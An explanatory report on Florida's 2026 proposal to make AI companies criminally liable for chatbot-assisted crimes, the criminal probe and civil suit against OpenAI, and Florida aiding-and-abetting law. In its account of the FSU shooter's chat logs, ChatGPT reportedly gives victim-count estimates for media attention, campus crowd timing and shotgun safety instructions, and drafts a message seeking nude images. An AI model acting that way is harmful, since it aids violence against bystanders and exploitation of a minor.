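# Florida Attorney General Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties on AI companies whose chatbots aid crimes

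## What Uthmeier proposed in Tampa

On 8 September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed state laws that would make companies criminally liable when their AI chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, take part in crimes. When someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, prosecutors normally charge the user. Uthmeier wants to let them charge the company too, and let courts fine it, put it under supervision or stop it from doing business in Florida. No bill existed yet, and his office did not say what a company would have to know or intend for a jury to convict it.

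Uthmeier spoke at a press conference in Tampa alongside Mark Glass, head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement. In making his case, he said of AI companies, "They design, they control, and they significantly profit from these AI chatbots," as FOX 13 reported in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). In a statement that The Capitolist printed in *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), he described the chatbot as something close to an accomplice: "It answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place." He added that a company that builds such a product "is not a bystander."

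The two murder cases he mainly had in mind were the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, over which his office was already investigating OpenAI, and the 2026 killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, in which the suspect had allegedly put questions to ChatGPT. He also complained that technology companies had enjoyed "a hall pass" for 15 years while their products harmed children, according to Green's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*. He added that he did not want to ban AI.

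### Who would be liable, and what they would face

Any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that participates in a crime would be liable. According to The Capitolist, this includes companies with "practical control" over the system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. *AG Uthmeier Proposes Legislation to Make Tech Companies Liable*, in State AG Report, adds that making a system available to users in Florida would count, so a company could be liable even if its offices were in another state.

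The practical-control test makes sense given how companies build chatbots. One firm may train the underlying model, a second may wrap it in an app with its own instructions and filters, and a third may sell the app. A law based only on ownership could miss the firm that switched off a safety filter. The practical-control test focuses on whoever could have changed the answer the user got. But nothing in the reported plan limits the word "distributes" to companies with any power over the chatbot's behavior. Read literally, the word could cover an app store.

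Reports of the test also differ on whether the things a company might control are joined by "or", as in The Capitolist, or by "and", as in CBS News's *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. A reporter's choice of conjunction is weak evidence of what the proposal says, but a statute will have to use one or the other, and the choice matters a good deal for some companies. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anybody run the model on their own machines, controlled the design and training but has little control over deployment or safety settings after release. It could be liable for what strangers do with the model if the statute uses "or", but probably not if it uses "and".

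FOX 13 reported that Uthmeier also raised the possibility of extending the law beyond AI companies to social media firms whose own use of AI leads to crimes.

The reported penalties are fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitorship (supervision by an outsider who reports on the company's conduct) and suspension of business in Florida. Uthmeier conceded that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). Nobody specified the size of the fines or the length of a suspension.

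Suspension would be by far the harshest of these penalties for a company with millions of users in the state, and it may be the least settled. The Capitolist and State AG Report, whose accounts stay close to the written announcement, list only the other three. Suspension appears in stories from the press conference. FOX 13 reported that a court could suspend a business "in some cases" after a conviction, and Perry described suspension as a possibility. Uthmeier therefore seems to have raised the idea aloud without committing his office to it in writing. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* says the penalties would apply if prosecutors determined that a platform had participated in a crime. That wording is presumably loose, because a criminal penalty requires a conviction, and both FOX 13 and State AG Report described the plan that way.

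### Scams and medical advice

The proposal had two other parts. The first would seek to hold AI companies accountable when scammers use their platforms, according to FOX 35 Orlando. Glass said at the press conference that criminals were using AI to clone voices and write viruses and other malicious software, and that some of them had little or no previous experience making such things. Uthmeier mentioned scam calls from correctional facilities.

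The proposal is harder to apply to fraud than to the murder cases. A user who asks a chatbot where to find a crowd to shoot at may reveal the plan in the conversation. But a request to read out a script in a certain voice could come from a filmmaker or from a thief posing as somebody's grandson, and the company may have no way to tell which. How much a law requires the company to know therefore matters even more for scams than for shootings.

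Melissa Sims, a registered nurse consultant, also spoke at the press conference. Investigators arrested her in January 2025 based on a screenshot of a text message. She says that the message was fake and that nobody checked the original. The case was dismissed after she fought it for months. Her story is disturbing, but it is at least as much about careless police work as about software, and a law making chatbot companies criminally liable would not have made the investigators check the message.

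The other part of the proposal concerned medical advice. Uthmeier said that chatbots are not always accurate and are not licensed doctors, but can present themselves in ways that make users believe a person is giving them credible advice. He said his office had found cases in which people were harmed by following a chatbot's recommendations, but he gave no details in the published accounts.

What he wanted done about it is less clear, because reports differ on the role of the Florida Board of Medicine, which licenses the state's physicians. CBS News reported that he would work with the board to develop rules on chatbots and the unlicensed practice of medicine. FOX 13 reported that his office was already working with the board to investigate, while Perry wrote that he would call on the board to investigate. New rules would tell companies what their chatbots may say in future about a rash or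 a dosage, whereas an investigation would examine past conduct and assume that existing law on unlicensed practice already covers software. FOX 35 Orlando was the most cautious, reporting only that the proposal would "explore" whether chatbots could face liability.

The medical part of the plan also works differently from the rest. In the murder cases, a person commits the crime and the chatbot allegedly helps. If a chatbot practices medicine without a license, it isn't helping a human criminal. The user is the victim, and any offense lies in the chatbot's own answer.

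### The criminal law Florida already has

A crime usually has two parts, a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the mental element or *mens rea*. The mental element has several levels. Someone acts with intent if they mean to bring about the result, and with knowledge if they are aware of what they are doing or of what will follow. Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk, and negligence means missing a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. A few offenses, called strict liability offenses, require no guilty state of mind.

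The grade the law requires could decide whether a chatbot company is convicted. Suppose a chatbot tells a user how to load a shotgun, and the user then shoots someone. If the law required intent, the state would have to prove that the company meant for the crime to happen, which it could almost never do. A knowledge standard might require proof that the company was aware of this user's plan. For recklessness, it might be enough that people at the company knew the chatbot gave this kind of help to dangerous users and kept it running anyway. For negligence, the state would have to show that a careful company would have caught the problem. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the chatbot gave the help.

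Florida law already treats someone who aids and abets a crime, by helping or encouraging another person to commit it, like the perpetrator. Under section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes (2024), *Principal in first degree*, anyone who commits a felony or misdemeanor, or who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures such offense to be committed," is a "principal in the first degree." The state may charge, convict and punish that person as one, whether or not he or she was present. The section applies only if someone commits or attempts the crime.

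Uthmeier's office relied on this rule when it opened the criminal investigation of OpenAI. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's release, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). According to the release, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime may be a principal to it and is just as responsible as the perpetrator.

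That summary and the text of section 777.011 both leave out the mental element, which Florida's courts require. Under the standard jury instruction, quoted in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes, v. State of Florida* (2013), a defendant is a principal only if the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to, and did, "incite, cause, encourage, assist or advise" the other person.

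A chatbot's output fits half of this standard fairly well, since words that assist or advise are enough. The other half, intent, is harder to apply. Whatever goes on inside ChatGPT, it is not a person whom Florida can put on trial, and Uthmeier's hypothetical about it being a person leaves out the intent a prosecutor would have to prove on the company's part.

A state can charge a company with a crime, and Florida has long done so. In the 1960s, prosecutors charged a car dealership with grand larceny. In the appeal, *State v. Municipal Auto Sales, Inc*, Judge Pearson (1969) noted that both sides accepted that a corporation can be criminally responsible for its employees' illegal acts. The conditions he listed included that the acts were part of the employees' work, furthered the company's business, and were authorized or acquiesced in. A few years later, the Florida District Court of Appeal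 (1973) quoted a similar New York ruling that a corporation answers for what its officers do, and for the acts of its employees "of which it had knowledge."

These rules all depend on the conduct of people. A company has no mind of its own, so a court looks for an employee who committed the crime and for superiors who allowed it. A chatbot is not an employee, and no one at OpenAI typed the answers that a user in Tallahassee received. Based on its reported wording, the proposal would close that gap by statute, making a chatbot's participation in a crime grounds for convicting the company. This is the new part of the proposal, since the law already holds companies liable for crimes and punishes those who help commit them.

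It is hard to tell whether Uthmeier means to drop the need to find a guilty person. In Tampa he also described what his investigators were asking about OpenAI's executives. "What intentionality was there? How aware were they of the behaviors," he said, according to Perry. Those questions about the mental element are the right ones under current law. A new law that kept that element might add little beyond new penalties, but one that dropped it would create a far more severe kind of liability than anything in section 777.011.

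### What "participates" could mean

Perry reported that nobody had drafted the legislation. The Capitolist noted that Uthmeier's office had not specified what level of knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. FOX 35 Orlando said it was also unclear how prosecutors would decide that a platform had "participated" in a crime, how the law would fit with existing state and federal law, and how companies would tell lawful from unlawful use while respecting privacy and free speech. The proposal also did not list the crimes it would cover. CBS News referred only to "a crime", which, taken literally, would include everything from shoplifting to murder.

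The proposal had no text, so people described it in different ways. The legal news service MLex, in *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026), summarized the official statement as covering chatbots that "participate in criminal activity", which is probably the closest to the office's chosen wording. At the podium, Uthmeier talked about chatbots that "break the law" and that "engage in commission of crimes." Reporters wrote about chatbots that aid or abet, facilitate, assist in or contribute to crimes.

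These wordings would create different criminal laws, even though they mean nearly the same thing in conversation. The table applies each wording to one simple case, a chatbot that tells a future gunman when a campus is busiest.

| Wording | Where it appears | What the state would probably have to prove | The campus question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "break the law", "engage in commission of crimes" | Uthmeier, quoted by CBS News and FOX 13 | The chatbot's own output was an offense | Probably outside the law, since giving the busy hours is not a crime in itself |
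| "aid or abet" | CBS News, FOX 35 Orlando | A user's crime or attempt, actual help, and (on Florida's current instruction) intent that the crime happen | Covered only with proof of intent |
| "participate in" | MLex, The Capitolist | Unknown without a definition | Unknown |
| "facilitate", "assist" | Green, FOX 35 Orlando | The output made the crime easier | Covered, perhaps whatever the company knew |
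| "involved in" | State AG Report | The criminal used the chatbot in connection with the crime | Covered, as would be much slighter uses |

"Break the law" is the narrowest wording. It would cover the medical part of the proposal, where the answer itself is the alleged offense, and a program that generated illegal images. Oddly, it would arguably not cover the Florida State shooting, the case Uthmeier talks about most, because it was the gunman who broke the law.

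"Aid or abet" has the advantage of an established meaning in Florida's courts. It also requires intent, unless the Legislature expressly removes that requirement. A bill that relied on these words alone might add very little to what prosecutors can already do.

"Facilitate" depends only on effects. A chatbot that gives a burglar directions makes the burglary easier, but so do a map, a phone company and the maker of the burglar's car. Laws of this sort are usually limited by a mental element, such as intent or knowledge, so leaving it unspecified matters more than it may seem. "Involved in" is broader still, since a chatbot asked to correct the spelling in a ransom note would be involved in a kidnapping.

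Uthmeier's description suggests a definition in the middle. A chatbot that picks the hour, chooses the place and walks a person through the plan is doing more than supplying a stray fact. A bill could define participation as specific help given in a conversation that showed a criminal purpose. That would exclude the map and the spell-checker, but how clearly the conversation showed that purpose would be open to dispute in every case.

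Companies could also be liable for failing to report users to the police. Uthmeier said that the Florida State gunman's questions should at least have raised a red flag, so that police could assess the threat themselves. No published account lists a duty to report users among the proposal's provisions. But if failing to warn police counted as participation, the proposal would effectively require companies to report users or face criminal penalties, and they would have a strong reason to send police many conversations that posed no threat.

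### What the attorney general can do alone

Uthmeier can investigate OpenAI, and charge it under existing Florida statutes, without new legislation. The criminal arm of his office is the Office of Statewide Prosecution, headed by a prosecutor whom he appoints from a list of nominees and can remove. The Florida Statutes' *Office of Statewide Prosecution* (2024) lets the unit summon witnesses, demand physical evidence and file charges.

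The office can prosecute only crimes on a statutory list, which includes murder and any crime involving fraud, along with attempts and conspiracies to commit them. In general, the crime must also involve at least two of the state's judicial circuits, the districts into which Florida divides its trial courts. Local prosecutors, called state attorneys, handle the rest. However, the law treats a listed crime "facilitated by or connected to the use of the Internet" as occurring in every circuit. A state attorney would ordinarily handle a shooting on a single campus, but if the gunman planned it with an online chatbot, the statewide office could at least argue that it has jurisdiction.

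The list does not include practicing medicine without a license or any offense for companies whose chatbots participate in crimes. If the Legislature made the chatbot offense a separate crime, it would also have to add it to the list, or Uthmeier's prosecutors might have to leave much of the new law's enforcement to the state attorneys.

Only the Legislature can create the offense, add a new penalty, or change the mental-state requirement that now protects companies from liability as principals. The Florida Channel's *9/8/26 Capitol Update Extended* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office would work with lawmakers on a draft before the next session. CBS News reported that the session would be in March unless someone called a special session sooner.

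Lawmakers had already tightened the criminal law on AI that year. HB 1159 raised the crime of generated child sexual abuse material, the law's term for computer-made images of this kind, from a third-degree to a second-degree felony. The governor approved it on 31 March 2026 (Florida Senate, 2026), after the Senate passed it 37 to 0 and the House 105 to 0. Glass also spoke about such material in Tampa, warning that even fabricated images can delay investigations and devastate real families.

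HB 1159 differs from the law Uthmeier now wants. The Florida Senate's summary of *CS/CS/HB 1159* describes offenses by a person who makes or sends the images, and lists none aimed specifically at the company whose software produced them. But the bill does specify what a defendant must have known, which the Tampa announcement left open. It created a new felony of transmitting generated material, which applies to a person who "knew or reasonably should have known" what he or she was sending. If Florida put those words into a chatbot law, a jury could convict a company that had never noticed the danger, as long as a reasonable company would have noticed it.

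## The Florida State University shooting and the criminal investigation of OpenAI

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded five other people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old FSU student. His ChatGPT account held more than a year of conversations, with the last message about three minutes before the shooting began. A year later, those conversations led Uthmeier to open a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

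Ikner has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial. The following account of the attack comes from police and the grand jury that indicted him.

### The attack

Ikner parked a Hummer near the student union at 11:57 and got out with a shotgun, according to FOX 35's *FSU shooting report reveals timeline, gunman's actions, his weapons*, which summarizes the grand jury's findings. He tried to shoot a student, but the gun did not fire. He left it in the car, took out a .45-caliber pistol and shot at people in and around the union until a campus police officer shot him in the face, about three minutes after the first shot. The dead were Robert Morales, who worked in the university's dining service, and Tiru Chabba, a father from South Carolina. The grand jury concluded that Ikner chose his victims at random.

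News reports put the number of wounded at five or six, and some give both figures. The City of Tallahassee's *Probable Cause Template*, in which police set out their grounds for the charges, lists five survivors with gunshot wounds. It also lists two people who escaped unhurt after Ikner allegedly aimed or fired at them, which explains why he faces seven counts of attempted murder. The sixth injured person was probably someone who, according to the Tallahassee Police Department's *Statement from Chief Revell* (2025), got hurt while running away. Perry's report that the gunman shot six people besides the dead is therefore too high by one, though six is a fair count of the injured.

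### What the chat logs contain

The Leon County State Attorney's Office, which is prosecuting Ikner, released his ChatGPT records to reporters. The records contain more than 13,000 messages going back to March 2024, according to Orlando Weekly.

Many of these messages are ordinary questions about homework, haircuts and losing weight, which Ikner asked almost every day. But he also wrote repeatedly about suicide. ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) describes replies that alternated between concern and the clinical tone of a web search. ChatGPT told him it could not diagnose him and suggested a counselor or a crisis line.

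During 2024, Ikner asked several times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and whether McVeigh might have been right. In March 2025 he asked about terrorism and mass shootings, including whether the Virginia Tech and Columbine gunmen counted as terrorists, though many students ask such questions for classes.

ChatGPT also seems to have lost track of things he had told it. In September 2024 he said he was talking to a 15-year-old girl online and asked whether this was legal, and ChatGPT told him it was not. The following March he asked how to get nude pictures from a long-distance girlfriend, and it drafted a message for him. Orlando Weekly suggests that the chatbot had either forgotten the girl's age or assumed the girlfriend was someone else. The lapse is relevant to the shooting because hardly any single message in the logs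 is alarming enough to build a case on, and the danger is clear mainly when someone reads many of them together.

The night before the attack, Ikner wrote that God had given up on him. On the morning of 17 April he asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described a lockdown, national news coverage and condolences from the president. When he asked about the last school shooting, ChatGPT answered that there had been one two days before, and that it might have drawn little coverage because nobody died. At 9:27 he asked how many victims it took to get media attention, and ChatGPT gave a rough number. About a minute later he asked about that many victims at FSU, and it replied that such a shooting "would almost certainly receive national media coverage."

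Over the next two hours or so, he asked how to operate a shotgun and a Glock pistol, what happened to other school shooters, and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT said around lunchtime. Orlando Weekly reports that he asked a later question, at 11:54, about how to take the safety off a shotgun, though some reports treat the question about the union as his last. ChatGPT explained how and, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*, offered to "tailor the answer" if he had a different model.

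In the messages these outlets quoted, Ikner never says outright that he planned to shoot anyone, but ChatGPT did not press him. At one point it asked what he planned to use a gun for, and said it was asking so that it could recommend a suitable firearm or ammunition.

### What officials say about the logs

Uthmeier's descriptions of the logs go somewhat further than the published excerpts. He said in April 2026 that ChatGPT had advised Ikner on which gun to use, which ammunition matched it and when the campus would be crowded, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). The logs clearly include the advice about timing. They also include some advice about ammunition, since ChatGPT warned Ikner that one kind of cartridge would be dangerous in a shotgun. The claim about the gun is harder to match to the excerpts, in which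 ChatGPT offers to recommend a firearm but does not choose one for an attack, and the grand jury found that Ikner took both weapons from his parents' home. Uthmeier's prosecutors may have found a message that reporters did not quote.

His September statement that a chatbot "chooses the place" fits this case less well. His office told The Capitolist that Ikner had looked for locations where many people would be present. In the published excerpts, though, Ikner names the student union and asks only when it is busiest. A jury might well distinguish a chatbot that picked the target from one that gave the busy hours of a building the user had already picked.

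ChatGPT's answer about the shotgun at 11:54 is probably the most shocking in the logs, because of what happened three minutes later, but the shotgun never fired. Police wrote that it had either malfunctioned or not been loaded. All the dead and wounded were shot with the pistol. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the shotgun answer made no difference to the result. Prosecutors could reply that one of the attempted-murder charges appears to concern the student at whom Ikner aimed the shotgun, and that Florida's rule on principals also covers attempts.

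### From a civil inquiry to a criminal one

Uthmeier announced his first inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026, days after the chat logs became public. Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, quoted his claim that the company's activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting." WPTV reported that he also raised harm to children, suicide and national security, and said that subpoenas would follow. This was a civil investigation, which can lead to a lawsuit but not to a conviction. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June.

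On 21 April Uthmeier announced that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had also opened a criminal investigation. Prosecutors had done an initial review of the logs to see whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the crime, according to Fortune (2026). Uthmeier said the case was entering uncharted territory, and that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what." Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* reported that he would decide on the company's criminal liability after reviewing what the subpoenas produced.

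The Florida Attorney General's Office published the list of what it had demanded. Most of it relates to what people at OpenAI knew and when.

| What prosecutors demanded | Dates covered | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training materials on users' threats to harm others | 1 March 2024 to 17 April 2026 | That OpenAI knew people might plan violence with ChatGPT, and what it told staff to do about it |
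| Policies and training materials on users' threats to harm themselves | Same | Whether Ikner's messages about suicide should have led to a review of his account |
| Policies and training materials on cooperating with police and reporting past, present or future crimes | Same | Whether the company's own rules called for reporting a user like Ikner |
| Every version of these policies, with dates of change | Same | Whether OpenAI loosened its rules before the shooting, and what it found it could tighten afterwards |
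| Organizational charts and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT | 1 March 2024, 1 October 2024 and 17 April 2025 | Who was responsible, and so whose knowledge might count as the company's |
| Public statements and media about the shooting | None given | Little about earlier knowledge, but possibly contradictions with internal records |

A policy on violent threats could help either side. It would show that OpenAI had thought about the danger, which is part of proving recklessness, and the prosecution's case would be strongest if OpenAI had ignored its own rule. But a company that wrote sensible rules and trained its staff to follow them would look less reckless than one that had none.

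The published list covers only policies, training materials and employee names. It does not mention internal emails, safety test results, or any record of whether OpenAI's systems flagged Ikner's account before the shooting, though that evidence may decide the case. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said in Prothom Alo's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* that a more compelling case would probably involve internal documents showing that the company recognized the risks but did not take them seriously enough. He thought liability without such documents was possible in theory but difficult in practice. Training manuals rarely contain admissions like that, but prosecutors could use the employee names to decide whose emails to request next.

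A shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, which killed eight people, suggests what stronger evidence would look like. OpenAI had banned the alleged shooter months earlier, who then opened another account. According to Michigan Public, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the posts and that staff were alarmed enough to consider alerting police, but the company decided not to. People at OpenAI knew about a particular user in that case, whereas nothing made public so far shows that anyone there had noticed Ikner before 17 April 2025.

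### The University of South Florida killings

Later in April 2026, Uthmeier extended the investigation to the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida, in the Tampa area. The man accused of stabbing them to death had also asked ChatGPT questions, Central Florida Public Media reported in *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). According to The Capitolist, he allegedly asked about disposing of a body, possessing a firearm and whether neighbors could hear a gunshot.

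These questions are more openly sinister than most of Ikner's, but it is less clear that the answers helped anybody commit murder. Advice about guns is little help in a stabbing. If the suspect asked about disposing of a body before anyone had died, the question suggests a plan that a careful reader could have caught. If the suspect asked afterwards, the answer might have helped a killer hide the crime but could not have helped commit it.

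The case may be more useful to Uthmeier as evidence of a pattern. If OpenAI learned after the FSU shooting that people were using ChatGPT in this way, it would find it harder to claim in 2026 that it had not foreseen the danger. That argument would not help prosecutors with the FSU case, because it relies on what OpenAI learned after the shooting.

### Whether OpenAI could be a principal

Uthmeier argues, roughly, that OpenAI could be a principal to the murders because Ikner committed murder, ChatGPT's answers helped him do it, and OpenAI is responsible for what ChatGPT tells people. Each claim needs proof, and the last is the most contentious.

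At the April press conference, Uthmeier said his prosecutors had concluded that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. The comparison is meant to make the theory seem obvious, and it has some force. If a man had sat beside Ikner all that morning and answered every question as Ikner asked about a shooting at FSU, then media coverage, then guns and crowds, few jurors would believe that he had no idea what was going on. But Florida's standard instruction requires a conscious intent that the crime take place, so the man would have a defense if he was merely obtuse or didn't care. To convict OpenAI, prosecutors would also have to connect that intent to the company, and as far as the public evidence shows, no employee was reading the conversation as it happened.

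The mental state Uthmeier has said he is looking for also falls short of intent. He spoke of people who "knew that this type of dangerous behavior might take place" and carried on for profit. That is close to recklessness, which might support some lesser charge but would not normally make someone a principal to first-degree murder. This gap may be one reason he asked for a new law in September, before the investigation had produced a charge.

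Outside lawyers mostly see the same obstacle. Ramsden and Loring (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, called the mental element the central doctrinal challenge. Legal experts told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Prothom Alo, that negligence or recklessness was the most plausible basis for charges, and that such charges are often misdemeanors. AFP noted that earlier corporate convictions, such as Volkswagen's for cheating on emissions tests, rested on decisions people had made. In the FSU case, Tokson said, "it was a product that encouraged this crime." He still took the possibility of a conviction seriously and thought even a light sentence could badly hurt a company's reputation.

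Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that Uthmeier would have a hard time with the case. He also worried that companies would try to avoid liability by having chatbots guess which users are planning crimes, which would be a kind of surveillance. Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University Law School was more sympathetic, calling the case "incredibly important" for highlighting the dangers of these systems, whatever its outcome. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, told AFP that prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt and that regulation would be a much more sensible approach.

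### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible for the shooting. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters told NPR that the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." She described it as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

Most of the reported answers, taken one at a time, fit that description, since a campus website or a gun manual could have supplied them. The defense is weaker for the conversation as a whole. Ikner asked about a massacre at a named university two hours before he asked about the safety catch, and ChatGPT, unlike a gun manual, offered to tailor its instructions. Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker, which nobody blames when a driver kills someone.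 But a carmaker doesn't receive questions from the driver on the way. It is hard to say whether OpenAI "received" Ikner's questions in any sense that matters to criminal law, when only software processed them.

OpenAI says it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, identified an account it believed to be Ikner's and gave the information to police without being asked. It did not tell the Florida Phoenix, the news site whose report Orlando Weekly carried, exactly when it contacted police or how its reporting system worked.

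A week after the criminal investigation began, OpenAI described that system more fully in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated tools scan conversations for signs of trouble, and trained staff review what the tools flag, along with the surrounding messages and the user's past behavior. Staff can ban the user, and they pass the most serious cases on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The company says it applies this standard flexibly because a user may never state the target, means and timing of an attack.

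Ikner's messages come close to supplying all three, although he spread them over a morning and never connected them. Under the policy as OpenAI described it in April 2026, a reviewer who saw the whole sequence would have had good reason to call the police. But the reviewer would have had to act quickly, because only two and a half hours passed between the 9:27 question about victims and the first shot, and some of the most telling questions came after 9:27. It is also unclear how much of this policy existed in April 2025. OpenAI says it has since improved ChatGPT's ability to recognize warning signs across long conversations. After the British Columbia shooting, it also told the Canadian government that it would get better at detecting people who repeatedly break its rules. Prosecutors asked for the date of every policy change, presumably to find out which policies were in force when Ikner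 sent his messages.

The company has made similar arguments in court against victims of the shooting and their families. In one federal case, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It later asked the court to dismiss three such suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported. These civil cases have a lower standard of proof than criminal cases, so a win for the victims would not show that OpenAI had committed a crime.

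### Where the two criminal cases stand

The investigation of OpenAI was still open when Uthmeier made his proposal on 8 September 2026. Three weeks later, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) still described the investigation as a look at possible criminal charges. As of those reports, Florida had not charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

A grand jury indicted Ikner in May 2025 on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors want the death penalty. The court first set the trial for November 2025, then moved it to March 2026 and again to 19 October 2026 (Payne, *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed*, 2025). At a hearing in May 2026, his lawyer asked for more time (ClickOrlando, *FSU shooting suspect appears in court for first time*, 2026). The trial is now due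 to begin on 8 June 2027. State Attorney Jack Campbell told WTXL that the defense still had a long list of issues to work through, including Ikner's mental status.

The delay could also affect a case against OpenAI. To convict the company as a principal, prosecutors would have to prove the murders. If they charged OpenAI before June 2027, they might present much of the evidence about the shooting to a jury before Ikner's jury heard it.

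Prosecutors would also have to deal with the grand jury's report. It found that Ikner had acted alone, and officials said they had no evidence that anyone had helped him. It also found no early warning, according to WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025). The grand jurors were presumably thinking of human accomplices and of threats to people who knew him. Their findings would not bind a later jury, but OpenAI's lawyers would surely want to cite them.

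## Florida's civil suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, six weeks after Uthmeier announced the criminal investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) described the complaint as apparently the first of its kind. The complaint covers much of the conduct prosecutors are investigating, but a civil plaintiff doesn't have to prove a crime. The suit is therefore a fair guide to how much Uthmeier could obtain from OpenAI without the law he proposed in September.

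### The defendants and the ten counts

The defendants are Altman and five entities in the OpenAI group. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit foundation sets safety policy, one subsidiary owns the technology, and another develops ChatGPT and runs its subscriptions. By suing all of them, the state avoids an argument about which one was in charge. The "practical control" test in the September proposal seems meant to solve the same problem. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release.

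The state filed the suit in Highlands County, in central Florida, where it says ChatGPT has thousands of users. Four of the ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection statute. The counts differ a good deal in what Florida must prove about the defendants' state of mind.

| Count | Claim | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| I to III | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive business practices | For civil penalties, that the defendants knew or should have known |
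| IV | Unfair practice, through violations of the federal children's privacy statute | As above, and (as Florida pleads it) actual knowledge that children under 13 use ChatGPT |
| V | Negligence | Lack of reasonable care |
| VI | Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety |
| VII and VIII | Strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn | No guilty state of mind |
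| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation, against OpenAI only | Normally, knowledge that its claims about safety were false |
| X | Public nuisance | Unreasonable conduct, as Florida pleads it |

The consumer statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. A violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the penalty can apply to a company that was careless rather than deliberate.

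The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If the court counted 20,000 of them as one violation each, the maximum would be $200 million, about 0.02% of the $850 billion at which the state says investors value OpenAI. A million violations would bring the maximum to $10 billion.

Florida also wants damages, including punitive damages, and permanent injunctions. One injunction would stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent, and another would forbid it to misrepresent ChatGPT's risks. Uthmeier said OpenAI should pay by "opening up their checkbook and changing the program," according to PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*.

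### What Florida says OpenAI and Altman knew

Uthmeier's office said when it announced the suit that OpenAI had "knowingly released" a dangerous product and suppressed internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint's evidence for these claims is uneven.

The state's most useful evidence is OpenAI's own 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that the model could respond to unsafe requests with harmful material, including "advice on committing crimes." OpenAI published it two years before the FSU shooting, so it can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The warning helps the state show negligence, and perhaps recklessness, but does very little to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a crime to happen, which Florida's rule on principals requires. It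 also weakens the claim that OpenAI hid the danger, although few ChatGPT users are likely to read technical reports.

The complaint's most damaging allegation is that OpenAI rushed safety testing of a later model, GPT-4o. Florida alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. According to the complaint, OpenAI did months' worth of testing in a week, and Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. An employee later said that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch," and OpenAI's preparedness team conceded that the testing had been "squeezed."

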